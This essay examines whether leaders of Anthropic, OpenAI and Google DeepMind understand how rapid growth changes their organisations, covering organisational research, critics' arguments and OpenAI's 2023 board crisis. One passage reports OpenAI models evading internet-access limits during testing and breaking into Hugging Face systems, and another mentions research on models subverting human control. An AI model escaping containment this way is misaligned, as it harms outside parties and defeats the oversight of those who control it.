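# Do the leaders of frontier AI companies understand how their own organisations will change?

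## What does it mean to say that AI companies misunderstand themselves?

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer medical questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). The term has begun to appear in legislation, such as SB 315, an Illinois measure that obliges "large frontier developers" to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks and to hire an independent auditor every year (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*).

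Frontier AI companies started small, and some of their critics argue that their leaders do not understand how growth changes an organisation. According to these critics, the leaders think hard about how AI models will change and what rivals and governments will do, but plan as if their own company will keep its founders' goals. Academics have spent about a century studying how organisations grow and go wrong. The critics say that AI leaders neglect this work and that safety suffers as a result.

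### How fast the companies grew

Anthropic's figures are the most reliable, because the company had to file them with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. The headcount and revenue below come from that filing, as reported by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. OpenAI has published no prospectus, and its figures come from people who talked to reporters. Its staffing figure is from a Financial Times story relayed by Fortune (2026), its revenue is from The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, and its valuation is from a Bloomberg report relayed by Deutscher (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. Google DeepMind is a division of Alphabet, Google's parent, so it has no share price, and its staff and costs are part of a much larger company's.

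| | Began | Legal form | Headcount | Revenue or valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | Public benefit corporation | 7 founders in 2021; 5,300 in September 2026 | $16.3 billion revenue, first half of 2026 |
| OpenAI | 2015 | Nonprofit at first; the business is now a public benefit corporation | About 4,500 in March 2026; about 8,000 planned for year end | $10 billion revenue, third quarter of 2026; $1.25 trillion valuation |
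| Google DeepMind | 2010 | Division of Alphabet; Google bought DeepMind in 2014 | No comparable figure | None of its own |

Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was about 13.5 times what it had been a year earlier. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, citing Bloomberg in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), put revenue for the next three months at $16.8 billion, more than the company took in over the previous six. If OpenAI meets its hiring plan, at least four in ten of its staff at the end of the year will have joined since March. Several thousand people, many of them new, can't settle a disagreement over lunch as seven founders can, so they need managers, written rules and some way of deciding whose objection counts.

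Anthropic and the business arm of OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, an unusual legal form. Directors of an ordinary company work mainly for its stockholders. Under Delaware law, directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct and a public benefit named in its founding documents. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic gives this benefit as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term good. The law provides no formula for the balance, so a board can claim to have struck it whether it holds a model back for more tests or releases it on schedule. The legal form protects directors who choose caution but does not require caution, which is one reason Anthropic added a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit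 Trust, to elect most of its board.

### What organisational research studies

Organisational behaviour is the study of how people act inside organisations, including what motivates them, which group norms they follow, who has power over whom, and how they communicate. Organisational theory is the study of organisations as a whole, including how they get their structure and how they grow, change and fail. For example, a researcher in organisational behaviour might ask why a nurse who sees a surgeon skip a step keeps quiet, while an organisational theorist might ask why two hospitals that merge to save money end up with more administrators than they had separately. The fields overlap a good deal, and "organisational research" covers both.

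Four of their terms matter here. An incentive is anything that makes one choice more rewarding than another for the person choosing. If a phone company pays its call-centre staff by the number of calls they finish, they will hurry callers off the line even if no manager asks them to. Hierarchy is the arrangement of who reports to whom and who may decide what. A supermarket cashier who notices that the till overcharges for milk tells a shift manager, who may tell the store manager, who may ring head office, so the message can get lost even when everyone behaves sensibly.

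Culture is the set of shared, mostly unwritten assumptions about how people in a place behave. A new employee's contract may say that work ends at five, but within a week they learn whether anyone leaves then. In safety work, the most important assumptions are about what people are allowed to do. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, gives the example of a junior pilot who may override a senior one when safety demands it. The paper also rejects the idea that a company can install such a culture and expect a predictable drop in risk, since culture grows out of how people deal with one another. If that is right, a founder who writes down the company's values early and counts on them to hold is making a mistake that someone who had read this research would probably avoid.

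Drift is gradual movement away from a stated aim or standard without any single decision to abandon it. For example, a restaurant's cooks check the fridge temperature twice a day. In a busy month they skip the evening check and nobody falls ill. By spring they are recording the temperature only once a week. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to AI companies. They draw on the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, who described how organisations under steady competitive pressure move gradually toward the limit of safe operation, as each small adaptation makes the next easier to justify.

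### Three claims inside one charge

People who say that AI companies misunderstand themselves are usually making three claims at once:

- Neglect: the leaders pay little attention to organisational research.
- Surprise: their companies change in ways the leaders did not foresee.
- Harm: the gap between what leaders expect and what happens makes safety decisions worse.

Any of these can be true while the others are false. A founder who has never read a management journal may still foresee a great deal, having watched a previous employer go wrong. Anthropic's founders, for example, had seen from the inside how an AI company can change. All seven came from OpenAI, and former employees told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the group left mainly because it thought OpenAI's leadership was not taking safety seriously enough. A leader may also fail to foresee something that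 turns out not to affect safety, such as the size of the sales force.

Neglect is the hardest of the three to prove, because it concerns an absence. Evidence for it would include strategy papers that cover chips, rivals and regulation in detail but omit the company itself, or a senior team in which nobody has the job of thinking about how the organisation works. Silence in public essays is much weaker evidence, since executives write about what their readers want to hear about. Evidence against neglect would be signs that leaders plan for organisational change, and a few exist. Anthropic told investors that many employees had joined for its safety mission, and that morale could fall and people could leave if they came to feel the company was not living up to it. This reasoning is sound, but it appears among some 94 pages of risk factors, a part of a prospectus that lawyers fill with everything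 that might go wrong. It therefore shows that somebody at Anthropic thought of the problem, not that the leaders act on it. Asirvatham and Mokski's *The future of the firm*, an essay on OpenAI's website about where AI will fit in a company's chain of command, is weaker evidence still. Both manage teams at OpenAI, but they present the essay as their own view and not the company's.

The best evidence that leaders were surprised is a dated prediction that an observer can compare with later events. If a leader said the company would never do something and it did so three years later, that counts as evidence of surprise, while an early document describing the change in advance counts against it. Some surprise is normal in any organisation. Barkett and colleagues cite the sociologist Robert Merton, who argued in 1936 that purposeful action always has consequences nobody anticipated. Even revenue,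 which every company forecasts, is hard to predict. EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) that OpenAI's quarterly performance was running nearly 20% below its internal projections. So the useful question is whether AI leaders missed changes that organisational research would have led them to expect.

Observers can also easily mistake a change that leaders accepted for one they failed to see. Barkett and colleagues contrast drift, in which competent people sincerely believe that what they are doing is safe, with the "amoral calculator" model, in which decision-makers weigh the consequences of breaking a safety norm and go ahead. But someone who makes this calculation need not be amoral. A leader might expect commercial growth to strain the company's caution and still think this better than leaving the field to less careful rivals.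 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued something close to this, calling the company's course "a middle way" between not building the technology and building it recklessly fast. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the rivalry between developers as a "race dynamic in the fog of war" and called it a bad thing. These remarks, both in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), show that the two men have noticed the competitive pressure on their companies.

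The distinction matters because teaching can help a leader who did not know how organisations change, but will do little for one who knew and went ahead. In the second case, the remedy has to change what leaders want or what they are free to do. Many real cases probably fall in between. Suppose a research group agrees to sell a product to pay for computing power, then hires a sales team, then takes money from investors who expect sales to grow. The leaders might knowingly accept each step but never ask whether they would accept the combined result.

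A claim of harm needs the most evidence because it is a claim about cause. Someone has to identify a particular decision, such as a release or a shortened round of tests, and show that a better-run organisation would have decided differently. In July 2026, OpenAI models got round limits on their internet access during internal testing and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perhaps someone inside OpenAI knew the containment was weak and the warning never reached anyone who could act on it. Or perhaps nobody knew, or managers knew and took the risk. Only the first would clearly be an organisational failure, and the break-in alone doesn't show which happened. Barkett and colleagues cite the incident in support of their account of drift, but that is premature without the internal record.

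Barkett and colleagues argue that a company can complete every safety process and still drift toward failure, because drift works through those same processes. That may well be true, but if skipped checks and completed checks both count as signs of drift, no record could ever clear a company. A fair test has to specify in advance something that a healthy organisation would do differently, such as stopping a release on the safety team's advice despite the sales team's objections. Barkett and colleagues chose their historical cases (the *Challenger* shuttle, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX) for the quality of the records, and they present them as showing how drift operates, not how often it ends in disaster.

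### Why outsiders see so little

Those records exist because something went badly wrong and investigators could demand the papers. A company that has had no such inquiry keeps its papers private. Charnock and colleagues point out that outside testers of AI have mostly examined models through an external interface. Such testing reveals little about how the company makes decisions. The exceptions are recent and small. In March 2026, one person from METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in, but they could not query the model involved.

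Altman promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". When OpenAI announced the programme in November, critics told NPR, in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that it fell well short. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four outside organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Apollo Research will put six people inside OpenAI for four months and, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), won the right to explain the limits of its work publicly. But it will study models, including whether training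 encourages them to subvert human control and whether anyone could detect the attempt. Transluce, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests. Neither project is designed to examine who gets promoted or what happens to a researcher who asks for a delay.

Much of what the public knows about life inside these companies therefore comes from people who have left. They know things outsiders don't, but they are not a typical sample, and some left on bad terms. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. They had been involved in the Hugging Face investigation, and the company answered their open letter with an internal memo and a public statement, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers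 over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reported that OpenAI alleged a breach of trust, while the researchers said the firings would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns. Outsiders have no good way to settle that dispute. People who stay have a financial reason to keep quiet. NPR estimated the combined equity of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each, though the shares are surely very uneven. The law does not help much either. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that whistleblower protections are generally weaker for private-sector employees than for public servants, and private companies build most of these models.

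Outsiders are left with what the companies publish, and they have to infer a lot from it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, 50% for risk culture, partly because the company's framework mentions surveys of employees. The quoted passage is about asking staff to predict advances in AI, which has little to do with whether they feel able to object to a release. Executives' speeches are no easier to use as evidence. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei said that an obsession with safety had been in the company's "DNA from the start", which outsiders cannot check.

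A prospectus is better evidence, since investors can sue over false statements in it, but it is also written for an audience. After reading Anthropic's closely, Mowshowitz concluded that the company wanted to sound as much like a normal business as it could, and that it was playing down the danger of its technology and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, an investor who relied on the filing would think Anthropic less cautious than it is.

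## Who says the leaders neglect organisational research, and what do the leaders say?

Direct statements that AI executives lack a grounding in organisational theory are hard to find. The critics who come closest write mostly on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, and they infer the neglect from what the companies' plans leave out. In the strongest version of their argument, any frontier developer that promises to be careful is promising to slow down or stop at some point. Researchers may be able to tell when a model has become too dangerous, but stopping requires the whole company to act, including the sales staff and the engineers halfway through a project. The critics say that companies don't have the ability to stop by default, and that it takes years to build and is easy to lose during rapid growth. They conclude that leaders who assume the company will stop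 because they themselves would want it to have left the hardest step out of their plan.

An early version is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, on what would make a company worth trusting to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most mental work. It dates from May 2022, according to LessWrong's index page *organizational culture and design*, and a more concrete version followed ten months later.

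### Why a careful plan needs a company that can stop

In *“Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment” is organizationally hard* (2023), Raemon, the pen name of a member of the small team that runs LessWrong, examined a plan that OpenAI and some safety researchers favoured at the time. It has four steps:

1. Build weak AI that helps researchers work out how to control stronger AI.
2. Use those techniques to constrain each new model while raising its power bit by bit.
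3. Run the organisation so that people really do use the techniques every time, and pause if the next model would be too dangerous.
4. Finish with AI that is both powerful and under control.

People argue a great deal about whether the first two steps can work, but Raemon says the third usually goes unstated. It requires somebody to ask, before every increase in power, whether the next model is safe to run, with an indefinite pause as a real possibility. It also requires everyone with power in the company, including the engineers who could take their knowledge to a rival, to treat being ready to stop as one of their main jobs.

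Any one of several problems can defeat a plan to pause. Someone first has to notice that the time has come, and people are bad at noticing things that would force them to abandon a big plan. Employees who don't believe in the danger will look for ways round the safety rules, especially if they have sat through tests that were only for show. If the leaders do call a pause, a large research staff immediately needs something else to do. Telling them to stop work demoralises them. If they are told to find their own projects, some will go on making models more capable. Inventing new work for them uses up time the manager needs for thinking about the dangerous model. Staff who have never heard what happens in a pause may fear for their jobs and press their managers not to call one, and those who disagree can leave and do the same work elsewhere. A product team that never accepted the plan may also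 carry on working.

Raemon's reasoning is stronger than the evidence for how long the remedy takes. One example is Genesis Health System, which serves five hospitals in Iowa and reported a large fall in serious safety events after about eight years of changes to its management and culture. Raemon admitted not knowing exactly what the figure measured. The comparison is still worrying, because hospitals see quickly when they have harmed a patient, while AI developers may get no such clear signal. Another example rests on a conversation with a former laboratory worker, who said that staff handling dangerous organisms did as little for safety as they could get away with.

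The post's boldest claim is that AI companies will inevitably cause a catastrophe unless the people who work there make organisational fitness one of their top three concerns. Raemon thought they ranked it somewhere in their top seven. Raemon conceded that the claim might be impossible to argue persuasively, since it came from a decade of trying to change the culture of groups. That experience is not enough evidence to justify "inevitably".

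The post's account of neglect is also more qualified than its title suggests. The researchers and middle managers Raemon spoke to, who do not run the companies, agreed that the organisational problems were hard but felt less urgency about having a concrete plan.

Raemon argues that a trustworthy organisation may be far from a highly reliable one. An acquaintance, asked which organisations were fit to build AGI, named those that seemed generally trustworthy, and agreed that Raemon's own team at LessWrong would qualify. This alarmed Raemon, because the team likes to work fast and accept that things will break, and it had once broken the site's front page with faulty code. High reliability is a particular culture, found in places such as nuclear power plants and aircraft carriers, and people have to build it deliberately. Raemon thinks leaders who sincerely fear a catastrophe are an important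 part of it, but only one part.

### Critics who blame structure or self-belief

A later LessWrong post, *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* (2025), explains the problem with even less reference to anyone's intentions. In its example, a company must either accept a 10% chance of destroying the world or lose a fifth of its market for certain. If it cares only about money, the end of the world is no worse for it than bankruptcy, so it takes the gamble. Its employees would presumably object. But if applicants' estimates of the danger vary widely, and the company hires those who think the risk is low enough to accept, it will fill up with people who sincerely think the gamble is fine, without anyone having acted in bad faith.

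The post offers this as proof that such a thing could happen, without indicating how often it does. An OpenAI employee who writes as leogao replied that selection of this kind is "very real" there, because many people worried about extinction refuse to join and others leave under the stress. The employee doubted another suggestion in the post, that companies keep staff calm by splitting up information about risk. On this account the leaders' education hardly matters, because a chief executive could know the research well and still run such a company.

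Other critics think the leaders have too much faith in themselves. Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, argued that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively. A former employee similarly told the Washington Post that people there think it responsible to gather power because they see themselves as the responsible ones (extracts in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI*, 2026). This fits Raemon's distinction, since someone who is sure of everyone's good intentions has less reason to check whether the organisation can act on them.

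The harshest criticism is in a post about how the idea of "alignment research" came to serve more capable models at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. *What just happened?* argues that people who tend to produce the opposite of their stated goals can't be trusted with great power. This criticism is about results, so it would apply even if the leaders had foreseen everything. Mowshowitz (2026) is milder in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, calling the company's safety culture relatively strong but inadequate. He thought Anthropic could probably manage AI if that mainly required good operations and real concern for safety. Raemon expected careful plans to fail at this point.

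A profile of Dario Amodei in The Information comes closest to accusing a named leader of ignoring received wisdom. According to the Chinese translation in 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), he follows almost no conventional business precedent and seldom listens to anyone outside his inner circle. One investor thought he was more like a religious leader than a chief executive. But much of the criticism comes from investors. In a leading example, a director suggested a publicity campaign about AI's promise in fields such as drug discovery, like those Microsoft and Facebook had run in their heyday, and Amodei refused. Turning down advice about publicity doesn't show that he misunderstands organisations.

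### What Anthropic's leaders say they do

In February 2026, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he probably spends "a third, maybe 40%" of his time making sure that Anthropic's culture is good (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*). This is his own estimate, but even half as much would be a lot for the head of a company growing that fast. He explained that with 2,500 employees he could no longer follow every training run and product launch, so he worked on something that would affect all of them. By late November, according to Nolan, the company had more than 5,000 employees.

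Every two weeks Dario Amodei speaks to the whole company for an hour. He brings a three- or four-page document, covers a few subjects, from new models to world politics, and answers questions. Staff call the talk a Dario Vision Quest, a name he resisted at first because it made him sound as if he were going off to smoke peyote. He thinks the talks give him a direct connection with staff that he couldn't get by sending messages through six levels of management. Between talks he writes at length in his own Slack channel, often to answer employees' questions or address worries raised in internal surveys. He tries to admit problems and avoid what he calls "corpo speak".

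Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei is steering a possible $2 trillion IPO* (2026), compared Amodei's candour with the "radical transparency" of Ray Dalio, who founded the investment firm Bridgewater and encourages staff to criticise even its senior people. Some of Dalio's critics think such bluntness can make employees more guarded. Amodei's version differs in that most of the candour he describes is his own, directed at his staff.

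Anthropic also chooses its staff carefully. The Washington Post found that applicants have had to pass a "culture interview" even for back-office jobs, and one hiring manager joked in a text message that it was a bit like asking whether people were ready for the cult. Axios reported in August 2026 that interviewers ask candidates how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero as a result (Fore, *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, 2026). Amodei had reportedly worried that the enormous sums on offer would make it harder to keep people who care about the mission.

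The question probably doesn't filter candidates very well. Anthropic has advertised base salaries of $350,000 to $850,000 for staff software engineers, and some applicants reportedly spend more than $4,000 on private coaching, so many will have prepared a noble answer. One candidate wrote on Blind, an anonymous site for employees, that they had honestly told the interviewer they would not be happy. The question may be more useful as a warning, because everyone who hears it knows before joining that the company might one day stop and their shares could lose value, which is what Raemon wanted employees to understand.

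Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, who runs the company day to day, told business students at Stanford that much of the founders' success came from having known one another for a long time (transcript in McDowell, 2026). She and her brother had managed the other five at OpenAI, so the founders already knew how to give one another feedback. She also advised would-be founders to make sure they agree on what they are building. This is sensible advice for seven people, but it doesn't explain how several thousand people who start as strangers come to agree.

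She said that the people who built social media companies never meant to give teenage girls eating disorders. They chose metrics to optimise and built for fast growth. An organisational researcher would have little reason to object to this explanation, since it blames the measure of success rather than the engineers' motives. Her remedy was to imagine in advance everything that could go wrong. Yet Anthropic also has a measure it wants to increase, its revenue. When a student asked how the company handles the tension between revenue and safety, she replied that the two conflict less than people expect, because business customers dislike unpredictable models. She added that the strain has more recently been over time, since the company sometimes needs longer to understand a model's risks than customers want to wait. She gave the example of Anthropic's Mythos-class model, which the company held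 back because of its potential for cyberattacks, and said that in such cases its leaders come back to the mission. The example is evidence that the company can make customers wait, but one delay that the founders supported doesn't show what would happen if they were divided, or if the warning came from someone junior.

### Altman and Hassabis

Comparable statements by Sam Altman, or by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, are harder to find. For OpenAI, perhaps the closest is the essay on AI in the chain of command that two of its managers wrote in their own names.

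The best evidence against a general charge of neglect comes from Google DeepMind, though not from Hassabis himself. The company employs a Head of Organizational AI Research, Martin Gonzalez, whose *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) introduces managers to 16 ideas from current research. The company and a Stanford institute also invited academics to propose studies of AI in organisations, and scholars at more than 150 universities responded. Google DeepMind has offered itself to some of the chosen teams as a field site and source of data, which is access that very few companies give academics.

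The 16 ideas it wants to learn about include how AI agents will fit into companies, which human skills will lose value and whether software can simulate a team before a merger. Some of this comes close to the critics' concerns. Gonzalez notes that success often depends on "invisible, emergent interactions that leaders cannot plan", and that people deep inside an organisation may put local goals ahead of the company's. But he is writing for executives in every industry about what AI will do to their organisations. None of the 16 headings covers how an AI developer keeps its own standards while racing its rivals.

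### Whether attention amounts to understanding

The work that reporters and Anthropic's leaders describe at the company falls into four kinds, which get very unequal attention.

| Kind of work | What the leaders do or describe | Public attention |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | Fortnightly talks, a Slack channel, replies to staff surveys | Most |
| Selection of staff | Culture interviews, the question about worthless stock, hiring people they trust | A good deal |
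| Structure | Public benefit corporation, a trust that elects most of the board, Dario Amodei's single direct report | Some, mostly about the top of the company |
| Incentives | Worry about what sudden wealth does to commitment | Least |

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has one direct report, his chief of staff, and everyone else reports to his sister, according to *Dario Amodei only has 1 direct report, his chief of staff* (Fore, 2026). He called this "incredibly freeing", and it probably helps explain how he finds time to write long essays. It may also cut him off from bad news, since managers will naturally take awkward news to the person they report to. Whether that happens depends on how well the siblings talk to each other, which outsiders can't judge.

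Some of the imbalance comes from the questions leaders are asked and the purposes of the documents their companies publish. Patel had asked how a chief executive finds time to write 50-page memos, so he got an answer about communication. The five main headings of Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) cover solving the technical problems of AI safety, making safe practice universal, strengthening democracy, expanding prosperity and sharing the benefits. None of them is about Anthropic as an organisation, which is reasonable because the report is meant to set out how the company defines success for humanity.

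Raemon wanted organisational fitness to be among a company's top three priorities, led by someone with the chief executive's backing, and thought culture mattered more than written process. Amodei, who spends a third of his time on culture, surely meets that standard. It is less clear that he is trying to build all the right qualities. He told Patel that he wants people to work as a team, believe in the mission and trust that their colleagues are there for the right reasons, and he contrasted this with other AI companies where people fight and backstab. Those qualities make a company trustworthy, but to be reliable it also needs people who interrupt when something looks wrong, and a strong sense of shared purpose can make that harder. The Washington Post described a set of beliefs that staff treat as "obvious, urgent and righteous". An engineer who suspects that a colleague cut a test short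 may find it difficult to say so in a question session with several thousand people who share those beliefs.

A leader can also pay close attention and still have the wrong picture. *The Bitter Lesson versus The Garbage Can*, by the business academic Ethan Mollick, retells a case from Ruthanne Huising's research in which a manager showed a chief executive a map of how work really moved through his company. The chief executive put his head on the table, said that things were even worse than he had imagined, and admitted that his grasp of the operation had been imaginary. Until then, some employees had hoped that one or two people at the top knew what was going on. This is a single anecdote, but it shows that testing a leader's understanding would mean comparing the leader's description of the company with what its staff actually do. No outsider has done that at Anthropic.

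### Knowing without citing

One defence of the leaders is that people who run organisations often understand them without having read the research. A good head teacher may know more about staff-room politics than many professors of management. AI companies have people like this. In the exchange about responsible employees, leogao wrote that any company of more than ten people "requires constant effort to maintain culture", and that splintering is inevitable when a company grows as fast as OpenAI has. leogao cited no research, but much the same would appear in a textbook chapter on growth.

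Amodei gave an even better example. He told Patel he worries that someone will come into his office with half a page of notes and give him two minutes to choose between A and B. He won't know which to choose and will have to eat lunch, so he'll pick B, and that will turn out to be the most important decision of all. Organisational theorists call this the garbage can model, in which problems, solutions and busy people get thrown together and the outcome depends heavily on which of them happen to be there at the time. Amodei didn't use that term. He offered the example to illustrate how fast everything was moving, and did not say how Anthropic tries to keep its most important decisions from reaching him in that way.

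This defence answers the crude charge that the leaders are ignorant, but it doesn't cover rare events. Founders get plenty of feedback about hiring, and quick feedback when they give a bad talk. But hardly anyone at these companies has lived through a catastrophe that built up slowly while every team did its job, and they can't safely learn about one by trial and error. Researchers who compare many accidents in other industries can supply cases that a single career would not, and neglecting their work would do the most harm here. People can also learn from experience what is likely to go wrong and still not prepare for it, as Raemon found with the managers who agreed that a pause would be hard but had no detailed plan for one.

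On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised to pace the training and release of AI systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they are safe. Earlier in the year the company had dropped a pledge not to train beyond a certain level of capability unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards, citing competition and the lack of regulation. The new promise therefore depends heavily on judgement and on the company's ability to act on it. In early November Anthropic was advertising about 120 jobs in sales and just over 60 in AI research and engineering. If it does pause, the new salespeople will want to know who decided, how long the pause will last and whether they still have a job, and Amodei doesn't answer those questions in his account of his work on culture.

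## Have the leaders' expectations about their own companies come true?

Amodei's promise to take as long as necessary over safety is partly a forecast about Anthropic, because he can keep it only if his staff, investors and customers let him. AI leaders have been making such promises since 2015, and many can now be compared with what happened.

Leaders who broke a promise were not necessarily surprised by the change, since they may have accepted it or had it forced on them. The company's own explanation is weak evidence of which happened, because it looks better to have been surprised than to have knowingly broken a promise. The leaders' writing from before the change is better evidence, and OpenAI's leaders wrote a lot.

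### OpenAI's plan to do without investors

In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a nonprofit research company, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its backers, who included Altman and Elon Musk, had pledged $1 billion, and the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

OpenAI never received most of the money it expected, and the full amount would not have been enough. In a history of its own structure, OpenAI (2024) says it received $137 million in cash donations, plus computing credits. The founders had thought that progress depended more on top researchers' ideas than on supercomputers. According to *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* (Luciano-Adams, 2026), a successful demonstration at a gaming event in 2017 persuaded them that they could compete with Google, but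 only with far more capital. They argued for months about who should control a commercial version of OpenAI, and Musk left in 2018.

In March 2019 OpenAI announced a "capped-profit" company controlled by its nonprofit (OpenAI, 2019). The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would belong to the nonprofit. Investors and employees signed documents accepting that OpenAI's mission came before their financial interests.

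OpenAI's founders do seem to have been surprised by how much money they would need. In 2019 they thought building AGI would take about $10 billion. In a May 2025 letter to employees, Altman said the company's services required hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually require trillions. "We had no idea this was going to be the state of the world," he wrote (OpenAI, 2025). The founders could not have learned from organisational research how much computing power a language model needs, so this mistake is weak evidence for the critics.

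In 2019, OpenAI said that it would concentrate entirely on new technology, "not commercial products", and hoped to work out how to earn a return only once it had created safe AGI. It released its first product the next year. The company says that to raise more capital, it had to show it could generate revenue. The organisational theorists Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik had argued in 1978 that organisations come under the influence of whoever supplies the resources they can't do without. Their argument implies that investors would ask about revenue well before AGI arrived.

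### The promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI committed to stop competing with and start helping any other "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. OpenAI feared that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for safety precautions.

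OpenAI repeated the idea in 2019, adding that it would merge with such a project even if investors got nothing. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in early 2023, OpenAI cited the clause and the cap on profits as two ways its structure kept its incentives aligned with a good outcome.

The five principles that Altman set out in April in *Our principles* (2026) don't include the clause. Euronews (2026) compared the two documents and found no mention of stepping aside in the new one. Altman did write that OpenAI expects periods in which it will have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. That commitment is weaker because it doesn't oblige OpenAI to give up its lead.

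It is hard to say whether OpenAI has broken the promise. The company left the charter on its website after publishing the new principles, and it has never announced that a rival met the conditions. It also decides for itself whether a rival is safety-conscious, so it could always conclude that none qualifies. But the founders can't plausibly say competition surprised them, because they wrote the clause in case of a race. If the clause no longer guides the company, its leaders have accepted a danger they once described clearly.

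In the same 2018 document, OpenAI correctly predicted that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less of its research. Five years later, it withheld the size and design of its GPT-4 model, citing competition as well as safety.

### Could the board dismiss Sam Altman?

In 2023 Altman responded to worries about his power by telling Bloomberg, "The board can fire me; I think that's important" (quoted in Analytics India Magazine). The nonprofit's directors controlled the whole company and did not answer to shareholders, and Altman held no equity. Tasha McCauley, who had joined the board in 2018, believed this structure would help OpenAI resist pressure from investors, according to The Mendocino Voice's account of her court testimony (2026).

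By November 2023 the board had only six members. Altman said in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman* that it had lost three in about a year and the rest could not agree on whom to add. The six were Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, McCauley, the researcher Helen Toner and the technology executive Adam D'Angelo.

These four had come to distrust Altman. McCauley testified that Altman resisted oversight and that the directors doubted what he told them. Toner said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). According to RTÉ, Sutskever spent about a year gathering evidence for the directors that Altman had shown what he called a "consistent pattern of lying". Altman told the same court that he had not been trying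 to deceive the board.

On Friday 17 November the four directors dismissed Altman. OpenAI (2023) said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, and that this had hindered its work. The board made the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman. Brockman resigned that evening.

Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI but had no seat on its board. That Friday its chief executive, Satya Nadella, declared his support for Murati and pointed out that Microsoft had a long-term agreement giving it "full access to everything we need". *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (Nadella, 2023) collects his statements from the following days.

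Altman says two directors called him on Saturday morning, said they had not meant to destabilise the company and asked whether he would discuss coming back. On Sunday he went to the office to negotiate, but the board chose a new interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming company Twitch. Nadella then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at Microsoft.

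By Monday more than 500 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter to the board, according to FOX Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*. In it they called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI". They said they would leave for Microsoft, which had assured them that it had jobs for everyone, unless the whole board resigned and brought back Altman and Brockman, according to Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*. They also alleged that the directors had told managers that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. The number of signatures reached at least 725, according to Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten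 to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023).

On Tuesday the board gave in, and Altman returned as chief executive. D'Angelo was the only director who kept his seat. Bret Taylor, a software executive, became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, also joined. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer. Altman and Taylor thanked staff for their support in messages at the end of the month, and Altman said the company had not lost a single employee.

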